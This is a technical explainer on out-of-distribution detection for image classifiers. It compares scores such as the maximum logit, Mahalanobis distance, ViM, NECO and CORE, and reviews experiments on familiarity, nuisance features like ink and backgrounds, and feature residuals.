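In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that the maximum logit succeeds mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. Many features respond when a pattern such as a floppy ear is present and are near zero otherwise. A dog activates many of the features with positive weights for "dog". An airplane activates few of the features that favor either animal, so both its logits are low. The network doesn't need a feature for wings to produce this result. The hypothesis also suggests why better classifiers detect more new objects. Their features are more specific, so fewer of them respond to a new object by accident.

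Dietterich and Guyer first checked that new objects activate fewer features. They trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the six known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images of the other four classes averaged about 6.

The missing features might have described backgrounds, so they ran a second experiment to find out which features depend on the object. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in photographs of the eight known kinds and left the rest sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. They sorted the features by whether blurring lowered or raised their activation, and by whether their weight for the class was positive or negative.

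This sorting helps explain why new objects get low logits. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the logit was about 7.5 below its average for known objects. Features that respond to an object's presence and count in favor of the class accounted for 6.2 of that drop, while those that respond to its presence and count against the class accounted for 0.13. If the network were detecting something foreign about new objects, one would expect it to show up in the second group. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

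The method can overlook features that respond to an object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline in place. Later work is nonetheless consistent with the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that OOD images were harder to detect when they shared more features with the training images. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also interprets the maximum logit as a measure of the extent to which an input has the characteristics of the known classes.

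A monitor that flags objects for lacking familiar features should raise false alarms when a familiar object is partly hidden. Dietterich and Guyer used the blurred photographs as an extreme case of such hiding. The AUROC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.671 when both were sharp to 0.540 when only the known objects were blurred.

They also predicted that training on additional classes would help, even if the monitor never used those classes directly. They chose 10 classes from CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as new. They then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. In both cases the score was the maximum logit over the 10 known classes. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

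This is a large gain from data that contained none of the new classes. The second network's features were more specialized, and a few of them responded to almost none of the known images. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones, so the network seems to have become better at recognizing familiarity, with no change in what the score measures. But the second network also trained on about nine times as many images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more classes from that of more data.

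The most worrying prediction is that a monitor that uses the maximum logit will accept photographs that contain both a familiar and a new object. If a dog is sitting in front of an airplane, the dog activates the features that favor "dog", and the logit for "dog" stays high. The monitor would reject the photograph only if the airplane lowered that logit, and the blurring experiment suggests that new objects barely activate the features that would do so. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding familiar features to the background.

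Dietterich and Guyer didn't test this case, and they excluded photographs of several objects from the blurring experiment. They propose locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which helps only if the locating system also finds unfamiliar objects. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) draws a broader conclusion from the hypothesis: detectors that use only familiar features will consistently miss anomalies that consist of something truly new, so they also need a way to capture new features.

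### Splitting the error

A monitor might miss an airplane because the features don't distinguish it from a dog, or because the score weights the distinguishing features badly. Dietterich's talk describes an experiment by Risheek Garrepalli that estimates how much each problem contributes. Garrepalli trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10, and the maximum logit detected the other four with an AUROC of 0.776. He then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the same features with each image labeled "known" or "new". This classifier, called an oracle because a real monitor wouldn't have these labels, reached 0.905. An oracle using features from a network trained on all ten classes reached 0.987.

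By this estimate, the score missed 0.129 of AUROC that was available in the features, and the encoder had already lost another 0.082 that was available in the images. With 80 known and 20 new classes from CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.072 and 0.020, so the score again accounted for more of the loss than the encoder.

Li and colleagues made a similar split for four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, using a linear classifier as the oracle. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to indistinguishable features, and call it irreducible for any detector that uses those features. Their clearest example of such overlap is the small network that barely separated new dogs from known cats, with an AUROC of 0.537.

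They next estimated how much irrelevant features lower the Mahalanobis score's AUROC. They computed principal components from the normal and OOD images together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. For example, if the AUROC was 0.75 with the ordinary score, 0.87 with the selected components and 0.95 with the oracle, they would attribute 0.12 to irrelevant features, 0.05 to indistinguishable ones and 0.08 to other causes. Selecting components this way gave the average gain of over 10 points mentioned earlier. For the two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), it removed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary score and the oracle.

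But in one of the transformers, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new object classes, made the detector considerably worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Monitors that combine several layers have a related problem. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) finds that the best layer varies with the kind of input, and warns that layer weights tuned on one set of OOD examples may not work well on another.

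Larger networks reduce both kinds of error but don't eliminate them. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was trained on unlabeled internet-scale data, and indistinguishable features still lowered its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by over 5 points. The best of six standard scores also remained well below the oracle.

The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear oracle can miss information that a nonlinear detector could use. It may gain nothing from features whose combinations reveal a foreign input, as in the exclusive-or example. Dietterich reported that the extra information in his features was not easily available to linear models, which is a reason to use a random forest. So a nonlinear detector might distinguish some of what Li and colleagues count as indistinguishable. Their results on irrelevant features don't have this problem, since the selected components improved an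 existing score.

### Why the maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer predicted from the familiarity hypothesis that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis score, because the maximum logit weights each feature by its relevance to a class, while the Mahalanobis score treats every feature as potentially relevant. The maximum logit did better in all five of their tests. Its AUROC was 0.883 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.597 for the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet, with new classes similar to the known ones, the AUROCs were 0.732 and 0.515, respectively. Even with the extra 80 classes in training, the Mahalanobis score reached only 0.588 on CIFAR-100.

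The Mahalanobis score, which got 0.597, and the score that got 0.883 both came from the same network and used the features that the task needs. The information behind the 0.883 was therefore also available to the Mahalanobis score, which failed because it weighted the features badly. The comparison doesn't test whether other features would help, so it isn't strong evidence that a monitor should use only the features that the task needs.

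Besides using different features, the two scores treat unusually strong features differently. Under the maximum logit, an image looks more normal the more strongly it activates the features that favor a class. The Mahalanobis distance increases when features depart from their typical values in either direction, so a photograph with unusually strong dog features can look as suspicious as one with unusually weak ones.

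In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many of the Mahalanobis score's failures to the length of the feature vector, ‖z‖. If each class's features followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, their lengths would be nearly the same within a class. In many networks the lengths vary widely, and images with longer feature vectors get larger distances whether or not they are foreign. Foreign images with short feature vectors go undetected, including plain black and single-color images, which produce little activation in the network.

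Müller and Hein divided every feature list by its length before computing the averages and the covariance. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 was:

| Score | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| Nearest neighbor | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis with rescaled features | 34.9% |

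Even the original Mahalanobis score beat the maximum logit here, reversing the 2022 result. The improved version still uses features that the predicted class doesn't depend on, but it discards one number that was distorting the score.

Features of little use to a classifier can carry most of the signal for detecting novel inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the 512 principal components of a CIFAR-10 network's features into the 9 with the most variance and the other 503. Classifying images from the first 9 gave 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. But the 503 were better for detecting photographs of house numbers. A Mahalanobis score on them had an AUROC of 0.94, the same as on all 512, compared with 0.88 on the first 9.

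Giving such directions a high weight doesn't help in every case. Li and colleagues took the features of an ImageNet network and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions equally. This reduced the relative weight of directions with little variance, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. For the house numbers, however, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that ordinary distance, without the rescaling, had an AUROC of 0.89, which was worse than Mahalanobis distance.

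The distance between the OOD inputs and the training data probably explains part of this. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, whereas Dietterich and Guyer's new classes came from the same collections of images as the known ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on several networks and found a similar pattern in convolutional networks, the older kind of image classifier. Energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for OOD images close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew.

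The pattern also appears within a single network in Müller and Hein's results. On new classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, the maximum logit missed 53% of the images and the rescaled Mahalanobis score missed 62%. On textures, the maximum logit missed 48% and the rescaled Mahalanobis score 29%. But in another of their networks, the rescaled Mahalanobis score missed fewer images on both datasets, so distance from the training data doesn't fully explain the pattern.

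A score can detect one simple change to a signal very well and fail on another. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis score was better than scores based on the network's predictions when the recordings had shuffled channels or a changed sampling rate. It did worse than random guessing when a filter had removed the slow waves, tending to rate the altered recordings as more normal than the originals.

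These results support neither using every feature nor using only the task's features. The original Mahalanobis score uses every feature and sometimes fails badly, while using only the task's features would have discarded the components that detected house numbers best. *COSTARR* (2025) proposes a compromise that combines the features from before and after the classifier applies its class weights. The designer of a monitor still has to choose the balance between them, and normal data alone may not show which balance will suit the OOD inputs the monitor encounters.

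Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose good scores without any OOD examples. They measured how tightly each network's features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with the classifier's weights, then trained a model to predict from these measurements which scores would do well. After training on one family of convolutional networks, the model produced useful shortlists of scores for another. On vision transformers and a varied set of ImageNet networks, its shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size.

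## When features outside the task mislead the detector

A distance score uses many features that hardly affect the classifier's prediction. Some of them help to detect novel inputs, as with the photographs of house numbers, but others vary between normal images for harmless reasons. If a monitor weights these features badly, an incidental detail such as the color of a pen can determine whether it detects an unfamiliar object.

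*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 40 detection methods for this kind of dependence. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. Similarly, the paper reports that monitors of image classifiers tend to catch an unfamiliar object more often when it resembles the part of the image that matters for the task.

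Most researchers would expect the opposite, that OOD inputs get harder to detect as they become more similar to the training data.

### Ink and color charts

The largest experiments used a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its training set was about 25,000 photographs without ink marks, rulers or color charts. The OOD images also showed lesions, but with ink on the skin or a color chart beside it. Anthony and colleagues labeled these artifacts by color and compared each color with the average color of a lesion, a reddish brown. They classed red ink and red, orange and yellow charts as similar. They classed green, purple and black ink and green, blue, black and gray charts as dissimilar.

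In all, the study covered seven benchmarks and 11,355 labeled images, some of them photographs of metal nuts and pills. The researchers tried 3,795 settings of the 40 methods, such as which layer to use. They report the best setting for each kind of artifact, averaged over 25 separately trained classifiers. Three of the scores described earlier had these AUROCs:

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
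|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

Seventeen of the methods are feature-based, meaning they use the classifier's hidden layers. Their AUROC, averaged over ink and charts, was 0.071 lower for dissimilar colors than for similar ones. The average drop was 0.015 for the 13 confidence-based methods, which use the classifier's output or the layer just before it.

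On color charts, the maximum softmax probability did little better than chance with any color, so its performance could not drop much. Its smaller drop therefore doesn't make confidence-based methods the better choice. It did beat the Mahalanobis score on ink in dissimilar colors, though.

The 7.1-point average also combines two very different results. For feature-based methods, the average drop was about 12 points on ink and only about 2 on charts. The ink result relies on 22 photographs with red ink, compared with more than 2,300 in other colors. Training 25 classifiers shows that the gap doesn't depend on one network's starting weights, but all 25 used the same 22 photographs. Those photographs might differ from the rest in some other way, such as how much ink they contain.

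To test whether color was responsible, the researchers recolored the charts and changed nothing else in the photographs. When they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave the other charts the color of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 0.954 to 0.961. All 17 feature-based methods did better on the lesion-colored charts than on the blackened ones, by an average of 3.7 points. Color therefore affects detection, but the effect is modest where the evidence is cleanest. The researchers didn't recolor the ink, where the gap was larger.

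The effect also depends on the layer. At some layers of the network, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black ink, so someone who tested only those layers would have missed the effect.

The results for metal nuts are hard to interpret. Only eight images have black ink and eight have blue, and the two colors are almost equally far from the color of the nuts. The paper's supplement is also inconsistent about which color counts as similar. The pills are a clearer case, since detectors generally picked up red ink more easily than yellow, but there are only 18 of those images.

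### Darkening the heart

Anthony and colleagues also tested whether they could reverse the effect by changing the training images. They trained classifiers to distinguish chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart from X-rays with no findings. The heart appears bright in these images. They added a square covering 1% of the image at a random position in each test X-ray and varied its brightness. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was an average of 6.3 points lower with the darkest squares than with the brightest.

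Next they darkened the heart in every X-ray and trained new classifiers on the altered images. Dark squares were now easier to detect than bright ones, with AUROC an average of 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. This rules out the explanation that a bright square stands out more on any X-ray.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the classifier's attention to the heart caused the effect, because darkening the heart changed both what the classifier had to look at and what a normal X-ray looks like. An experiment that kept the X-rays the same and changed the labels, for example to a lung condition, would separate these causes.

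### Projecting color out

The researchers suggest that this happens because the Mahalanobis score gives low weight to high-variance components. If changes in an artifact's color move the features mainly along these components, the score discounts them. A photograph with black ink could then lie far from the training images in feature space and still get an unremarkable score.

To check this, they computed the principal components of the training features at one layer of the lesion classifier and measured how well each component separated artifacts of similar colors from artifacts of dissimilar ones. Components with more variance tended to separate the colors better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47), so color also affects some components with little variance.

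Their proposed fix removes the components that are most sensitive to color. If u₁ to u₅ are the five components that best separate the colors, and z is the list of features, the monitor uses

z′ = z − Σ_i (u_i · z) u_i

in place of z. They call the span of these components the nuisance subspace. They chose the components using photographs with color charts, then tested the result on photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on dissimilar ink rose from 0.636 to 0.758, while its AUROC on red ink hardly changed, going from 0.770 to 0.775.

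This success supports the explanation less than it seems. If the score gives color too little weight, the natural fix is to give it more, but projection gives those directions none. Removing a direction can only reduce an image's Mahalanobis distance, so it improves detection only if the direction was making normal and inked photographs harder to tell apart. The result suggests that these directions contributed more noise than signal, the kind of loss that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant features.

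The fix is also sensitive to the number of components removed and the detection method. In the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, removing ten components instead of five cut the AUROC to 0.594 on dissimilar ink and 0.537 on red ink, and removing 20 put both below 0.5. Projection greatly helped two methods that measure the size of the features, but it cut the AUROC of another, XOOD-M, from 0.808 to 0.685 on red ink. Anyone using projection would need examples of the artifacts to choose which components to remove and how many.

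A simpler alternative is color jitter, which randomly varies the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Strong jitter raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by 10 points on red ink and 12 on other colors. The resulting AUROC was about the same as with projection on other colors and much higher on red ink, though the classifier lost 5.5 points of accuracy. Strong jitter also reduced the maximum softmax probability's AUROC on red ink by about 11 points, as one might expect if jitter teaches the classifier to ignore color and so makes colored artifacts harder to detect. Light jitter barely reduced accuracy and still raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by 7 to 9 points, but it didn't close the gap between colors.

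### Detectors that don't use the classifier

The classifier's features don't seem to be the whole cause, because detectors that don't use them are also affected. Anthony and colleagues tested five detectors that they classify as external, and the average drop was 6.8 points, nearly the same as for feature-based methods. One of the five, RealNVP, counts as external because it trains a separate model of what is normal, but that model takes the classifier's features as input. Excluding RealNVP, the average drop is still more than 5 points.

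Two of the other methods show that the effect doesn't require a classifier. Deep SVDD trains its own encoder, first to reconstruct lesion photographs and then to map them all close to a single point. It flags images that land far from that point. Foreign Patch Interpolation trains a network to find patches that come from another image. Neither method uses the labels "malignant" and "benign", yet both had large drops, so the cause must lie at least partly in the photographs. One possible cause is that black and purple ink resemble the dark hairs and moles in normal photographs.

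The two remaining detectors use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They add noise to a photograph, have the model reconstruct it and measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original. A model trained only on normal photographs should reconstruct ink badly. The detector that compares the two images pixel by pixel was the only one of the 40 methods with no drop on any of the three skin-lesion benchmarks (ink, charts and recolored charts).

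Although this detector was consistent, its AUROC was only about 0.69 to 0.77, well below the Mahalanobis score's on charts. It also took almost 5 seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score. The other diffusion-based detector compares the images using features from a separate network, and its AUROC did drop slightly on charts.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the gorilla analogy suggests. An artifact's color affects how easily many detectors find it, and hidden-layer features are particularly sensitive to color. But the task model can't be the only cause, and a separate encoder may not fix the problem if it is trained on the same narrow set of photographs.

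### Familiar backgrounds

Nuisance features can cause a different problem when a new object appears in a familiar setting. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this by varying how often the background matched the bird in Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. A classifier trained on mostly matching images can use the water to recognize a waterbird. This correlation is spurious because the water predicts the label in training but isn't part of what makes the bird a waterbird.

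The energy score often failed to flag scenes of water and land with no bird in them. At the usual threshold (FPR@95), it missed 60% of these scenes when the background was unrelated to the bird in training, and 74% when the two matched 90% of the time. The results varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The misses fairly clearly happened because the classifier relied on the background. When backgrounds matched 70% of the time in training, it labeled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird".

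Distance scores also performed poorly on these scenes. The Mahalanobis score missed 69% of the empty scenes, but only 0.8% of images that shared neither the birds nor the backgrounds, such as house numbers.

Ming and colleagues also proved that such failures can occur in a simplified model with two equally common classes. The classifier combines the background features into a single number s, which it multiplies by a weight of 2β. If an input contains no evidence about the bird, the probability of "waterbird" is then

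1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

With β = 1, a background that gives s = 1.95 is enough for a probability of 98%. For any level of confidence, some background produces it, so a confidence threshold can't exclude all such inputs.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Zhang and Ranganath proposed training the classifier so that these backgrounds no longer help it. Their approach, which they call nuisance-aware detection, is nearly the reverse of reading more than the task needs. A feature that new objects share with normal images can't help tell the two apart, so the classifier's features should contain as little information about it as possible.

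The first step is to reweight the training images. If y is the label and z now stands for the nuisance, each image gets the weight

p(y) / p(y | z)

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each appear against the matching background. A waterbird over water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, while a waterbird over land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each mismatched image therefore counts nine times as much as a matched one. In the reweighted data, the background is uncorrelated with the kind of bird, so relying on it no longer reduces the classifier's loss.

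Reweighting is enough for scores based on the classifier's output. For distance scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty for any information that the features and the label together contain about the background. A second network is trained to predict the background from the features and label, and the classifier's loss rises as those predictions improve. Reweighting has to come first because a waterbird in the original data is itself a clue that the background is water, so removing every clue to the background would also remove features of the bird.

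Their argument for removing background information from a distance score depends on the score being imperfect. They acknowledge that extra background features would do no harm if a monitor knew the exact distribution of normal features and those features contained the information needed to detect new objects. But a real monitor has to estimate that distribution from limited data. An empty lake looks normal on every feature that describes water, so the monitor has to detect it from the remaining features, and small errors in describing those can hide the difference.

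On Waterbirds with 70% matching backgrounds, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.869. Adding the penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score too, but not on a set of colored digits. On photographs of faces, the results were erratic when the correlation was strong. The method requires someone to identify the nuisance beforehand, but not necessarily to label every background. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image in place of labels worked about as well.

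### Later tests

More recent work confirms that familiar backgrounds cause misses, but it also suggests that there are solutions besides removing background information. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 existing detectors on five sets of OOD images that shared backgrounds or other incidental features with the training data. The energy score averaged an AUROC of 0.613. On photographs of urban and rural scenes without the cars the classifier was trained to recognize, it got 0.384, so it usually rated the OOD image as more normal than the in-distribution one. The Mahalanobis score averaged 0.722 and the nearest-neighbor score 0.803.

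Their own method, SPROD, averaged 0.850 without any labels for the nuisance. It first averages the features of each class to get a prototype, then assigns every training image to the nearest prototype. A waterbird over land may be nearer the landbird prototype. SPROD puts such misassigned images in a separate group within their true class, gives that group its own prototype and then refines the groups. It scores a new image by its distance to the nearest group prototype.

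SPROD keeps the background in the features but describes normal images more accurately, with separate prototypes for combinations such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. An image of an empty lake is therefore less likely to fall close to a prototype. This fits Zhang and Ranganath's concession about exact distributions, since a better model of the normal data can reduce the need to discard information. However, the two methods haven't been compared in a matched test, and SPROD still did poorly on photographs of bald men when hair color and gender were correlated in the training data. Its AUROC there was only 0.616, and it missed 94% of the images.

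Zohrabi and colleagues also compared encoders on Waterbirds. Training a general-purpose encoder further on the bird task usually made detection worse, especially for methods that use features, even though the original encoder's features presumably contained plenty of information about backgrounds.

Another approach is to teach the detector which differences matter. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a diffusion model to turn normal images into artificial OOD ones. The model might replace the barn in a photograph with an airliner and keep much of the surroundings. They then trained a classifier to give uncertain predictions on the altered images, with a penalty for features that an altered image shared with its original. Because the surroundings stay much the same, the classifier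 has to learn from the object. Its AUROC on new classes similar to the known ones was about 0.88, roughly 6 points above earlier methods that also used artificial outliers.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a related idea to the parts of an image. It argues that features computed from a full image often mix in the background, which can raise the error rate, so its method reduces the influence of one region on the features of another. Researchers are still pursuing the principle behind nuisance-aware detection, but they rely less on someone naming the nuisance beforehand.

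### When a nuisance is a warning sign

Zhang and Ranganath give the example of a factory that wants to find defective products, not working products in new surroundings. A monitor that raises the alarm whenever the lighting changes would waste the inspectors' time, so it makes sense there to train the features to be independent of lighting.

In the skin-lesion experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. Ink has nothing to do with whether a lesion is malignant, so it is a nuisance by the definition used in nuisance-aware detection. But a hospital would want to know when the classifier receives a photograph on which it is likely to fail. Anthony and colleagues argue that a monitor should sometimes flag such an image even if the classifier labels it correctly, because the artifact may have hidden the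 evidence that would justify the label.

Their fix also requires choosing which features to ignore. Removing the color-sensitive directions helped the monitor find ink, presumably because ink also changes other features, such as edges. But if a faulty camera shifted the color of every photograph and changed little else, the removed directions might be the ones that would have revealed the fault.

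The tests of nuisance-aware detection don't show what such a monitor would do in that situation. For Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath used images of house numbers to test unfamiliar backgrounds, but these images also contain no birds, so a monitor could detect them without any information about backgrounds. The researchers didn't test whether it would flag a waterbird in a parking lot, and given their goal, it shouldn't flag one.

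A developer can reasonably decide whether the monitor should ignore a property by checking whether the task model still works when that property changes. If the classifier recognizes waterbirds on any background, the background is a nuisance and the monitor can ignore it. If accuracy falls when purple ink appears, the ink is a warning sign. This check requires examples of the change, which developers don't have for changes they didn't foresee. In that case it is safer to remove a suspected nuisance from the monitor's score than from the encoder, because a developer can restore a feature that the score leaves out but not one that the encoder has lost.

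## Reading the part of the features that the prediction does not use

The last layer's weights determine which changes to a classifier's features can't affect its prediction, so a monitor designer who has those weights can calculate the part of an input's features that the prediction doesn't use. This requires no OOD examples or list of nuisances.

### Changes that don't reach the output

Leaving out the constants b_k, the last layer computes all the logits at once as

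ℓ = Wz

where z is the list of features and W has one row of weights per class. The null space of W is the set of vectors n for which Wn = 0. Adding any multiple of such a vector to the features leaves the logits as they were:

W(z + λn) = Wz + λWn = Wz

ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions have no effect on its logits. Softmax adds one more, the direction that raises every logit equally. (The same count gives the cat–dog classifier's 511 unread directions: 510 from the null space and one from softmax.)

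Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a monitor on this fact. They show a picture under noise so heavy that a person would reject it, but the network can't distinguish it from the clean original because the noise lies in a null space. Their score, NuSA, is the length of the part of the features that the layer uses divided by the length of the whole, and a low score is suspicious. If the used part has length 3 and the unused part has length 4, the whole has length 5 and the score is 0.6.

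NuSA's results were modest. With five CIFAR-10 classes as known and five as unknown, it beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including a nearest-neighbor method. The features came from a larger network trained on all ten classes, so the encoder had already learned about the "unknown" ones. Cook and colleagues also added the score to the training loss, but their explanation is confusing. As written, the loss encourages the features of training images to have a large part that the prediction does not use, although the monitor flags inputs for having one.

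### The length of the residual

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, proposed virtual-logit matching, which adds the "neither" option that softmax lacks. They keep the top principal components of the training features, for example 1,000 out of 2,048. The residual is the part of a new input's features that those components don't cover. Its length times a constant α becomes the logit of an extra class, and the probability of that class is the suspicion score. They choose α so that the extra logit and the highest ordinary logit have the same average over the training images.

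Suppose the airplane with logits of 5 for dog and 1 for cat gets an extra logit of 7. The probability of "neither" is then 1,096.6 / (1,096.6 + 148.4 + 2.7), or 88%. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

α‖r‖ + E

where E is the energy, so ViM amounts to adding the length of the residual to the energy score.

On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.785 for energy, 0.841 for the length of the residual, and 0.909 for ViM, which combines the two. The residual did better than energy on textures (0.977 against 0.811) but worse on plants and animals (0.768 against 0.845), which had the shortest residuals of the four datasets.

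ViM's residual covers the directions along which normal features vary least, though, and these need not be the directions that the classifier ignores. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) examines the direction in ResNet-50 that raises every logit equally. This direction doesn't affect the softmax output, but it lies mostly along high-variance components, which ViM would remove. Scoring a principal-component residual by its similarity to training images gave an AUROC of 0.716 on OOD images far from the training data. Moving that single direction into the residual raised the AUROC to 0.906, and using the true null space gave 0.922.

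Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure the other side of the same split, the share of the features' length that lies within the top principal components:

NECO = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

Here P projects the features onto those components. The idea comes from neural collapse. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that late in training, the average of the OOD features becomes nearly perpendicular to the average of each class. They prove that under perfect collapse this OOD average scores exactly zero. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover individual inputs, which could lie far from their average in opposite directions.

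On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, NECO had an average AUROC of 0.941 and ViM 0.936. But Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of components separately for each OOD dataset, so a half-point difference is weak evidence that NECO is better. They also multiply NECO's score by the maximum logit. Without that factor, the average was 0.915, lower than the 0.930 of the maximum logit alone. They attribute this to the transformer having only 768 features for 1,000 classes, too few for the geometry of neural collapse. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and gained even more from the extra factor.

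*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) changes the residual by multiplying it by a random matrix, then measures how far the features move. A long residual generally moves farther than a short one, so the score is close to a noisy measurement of the residual's length. Huang and colleagues report perfect detection on one set of skin images, against three baselines. For the version without the random change, they report an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR@95 of 42%, which can't both be right, because an FPR@95 of 42% limits the AUROC to 0.979.

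Length also treats all directions in the residual alike. *MaRS* (2026) instead applies a Mahalanobis score within the residual. In one medical dataset, fewer than a third of the principal components of normal residuals accounted for over 90% of their variance, and OOD images stood out more along the remaining components.

### The direction of the residual

*CORE* defines the residual differently and measures its direction instead of its length. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, Yang and colleagues split the features into

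z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part determines the predicted class's logit. The second part, the residual, has no effect on that logit.

Before deployment, they compute z⊥ for some training images of each class c, average the results and rescale the average to length 1. This gives the class's typical residual direction, m_c. A new input's residual score is the cosine of the angle between its own residual and the typical direction for the class that the network predicts:

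cos = (z⊥ · m_c) / ‖z⊥‖

The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The confidence score is the negative energy, −E. Because the two scores have different scales, Yang and colleagues standardize each by subtracting its average over normal training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The final score is the sum of the standardized scores, and a low sum is suspicious.

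Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). One input has features (5, 2, 0) and another has (5, 0, 2). Both get logits of 5 and −5, so any score computed from the logits is the same for both. Their residuals, the parts of the features that don't affect the logits, are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the typical residual direction for the first class is (0, 1, 0), the residuals' cosines with it are 1 and 0. If normal images have an average cosine of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardized scores are 1 and −4, so the second input looks very unusual.

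Both residuals have length 2, so length can't separate these inputs. Cosine can also miss a difference that length would catch. An input with features (5, 8, 0) has a residual four times as long, but its cosine is still 1.

Yang and colleagues describe the sum as raising the alarm if either score is abnormal. This is only roughly true, because standardized scores of 3 and −3 add up to 0, the same as for an image with two average scores. Still, the sum did slightly better in their tests than a formula closer to taking the more abnormal of the two scores, with an average AUROC of 0.849 compared with 0.838.

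### What the residual adds

They tested CORE on five networks, each with eight OOD datasets. The average AUROCs were:

| Network and training data | Energy alone | Residual alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| ViT (transformer), ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
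| Swin (transformer), ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.849 |

The residual did better than energy on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-100, and the combination beat both in all five networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 networks, with 512 and 640 features, give noisier estimates of the residual. Those networks also differ from the others in their images and number of classes, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

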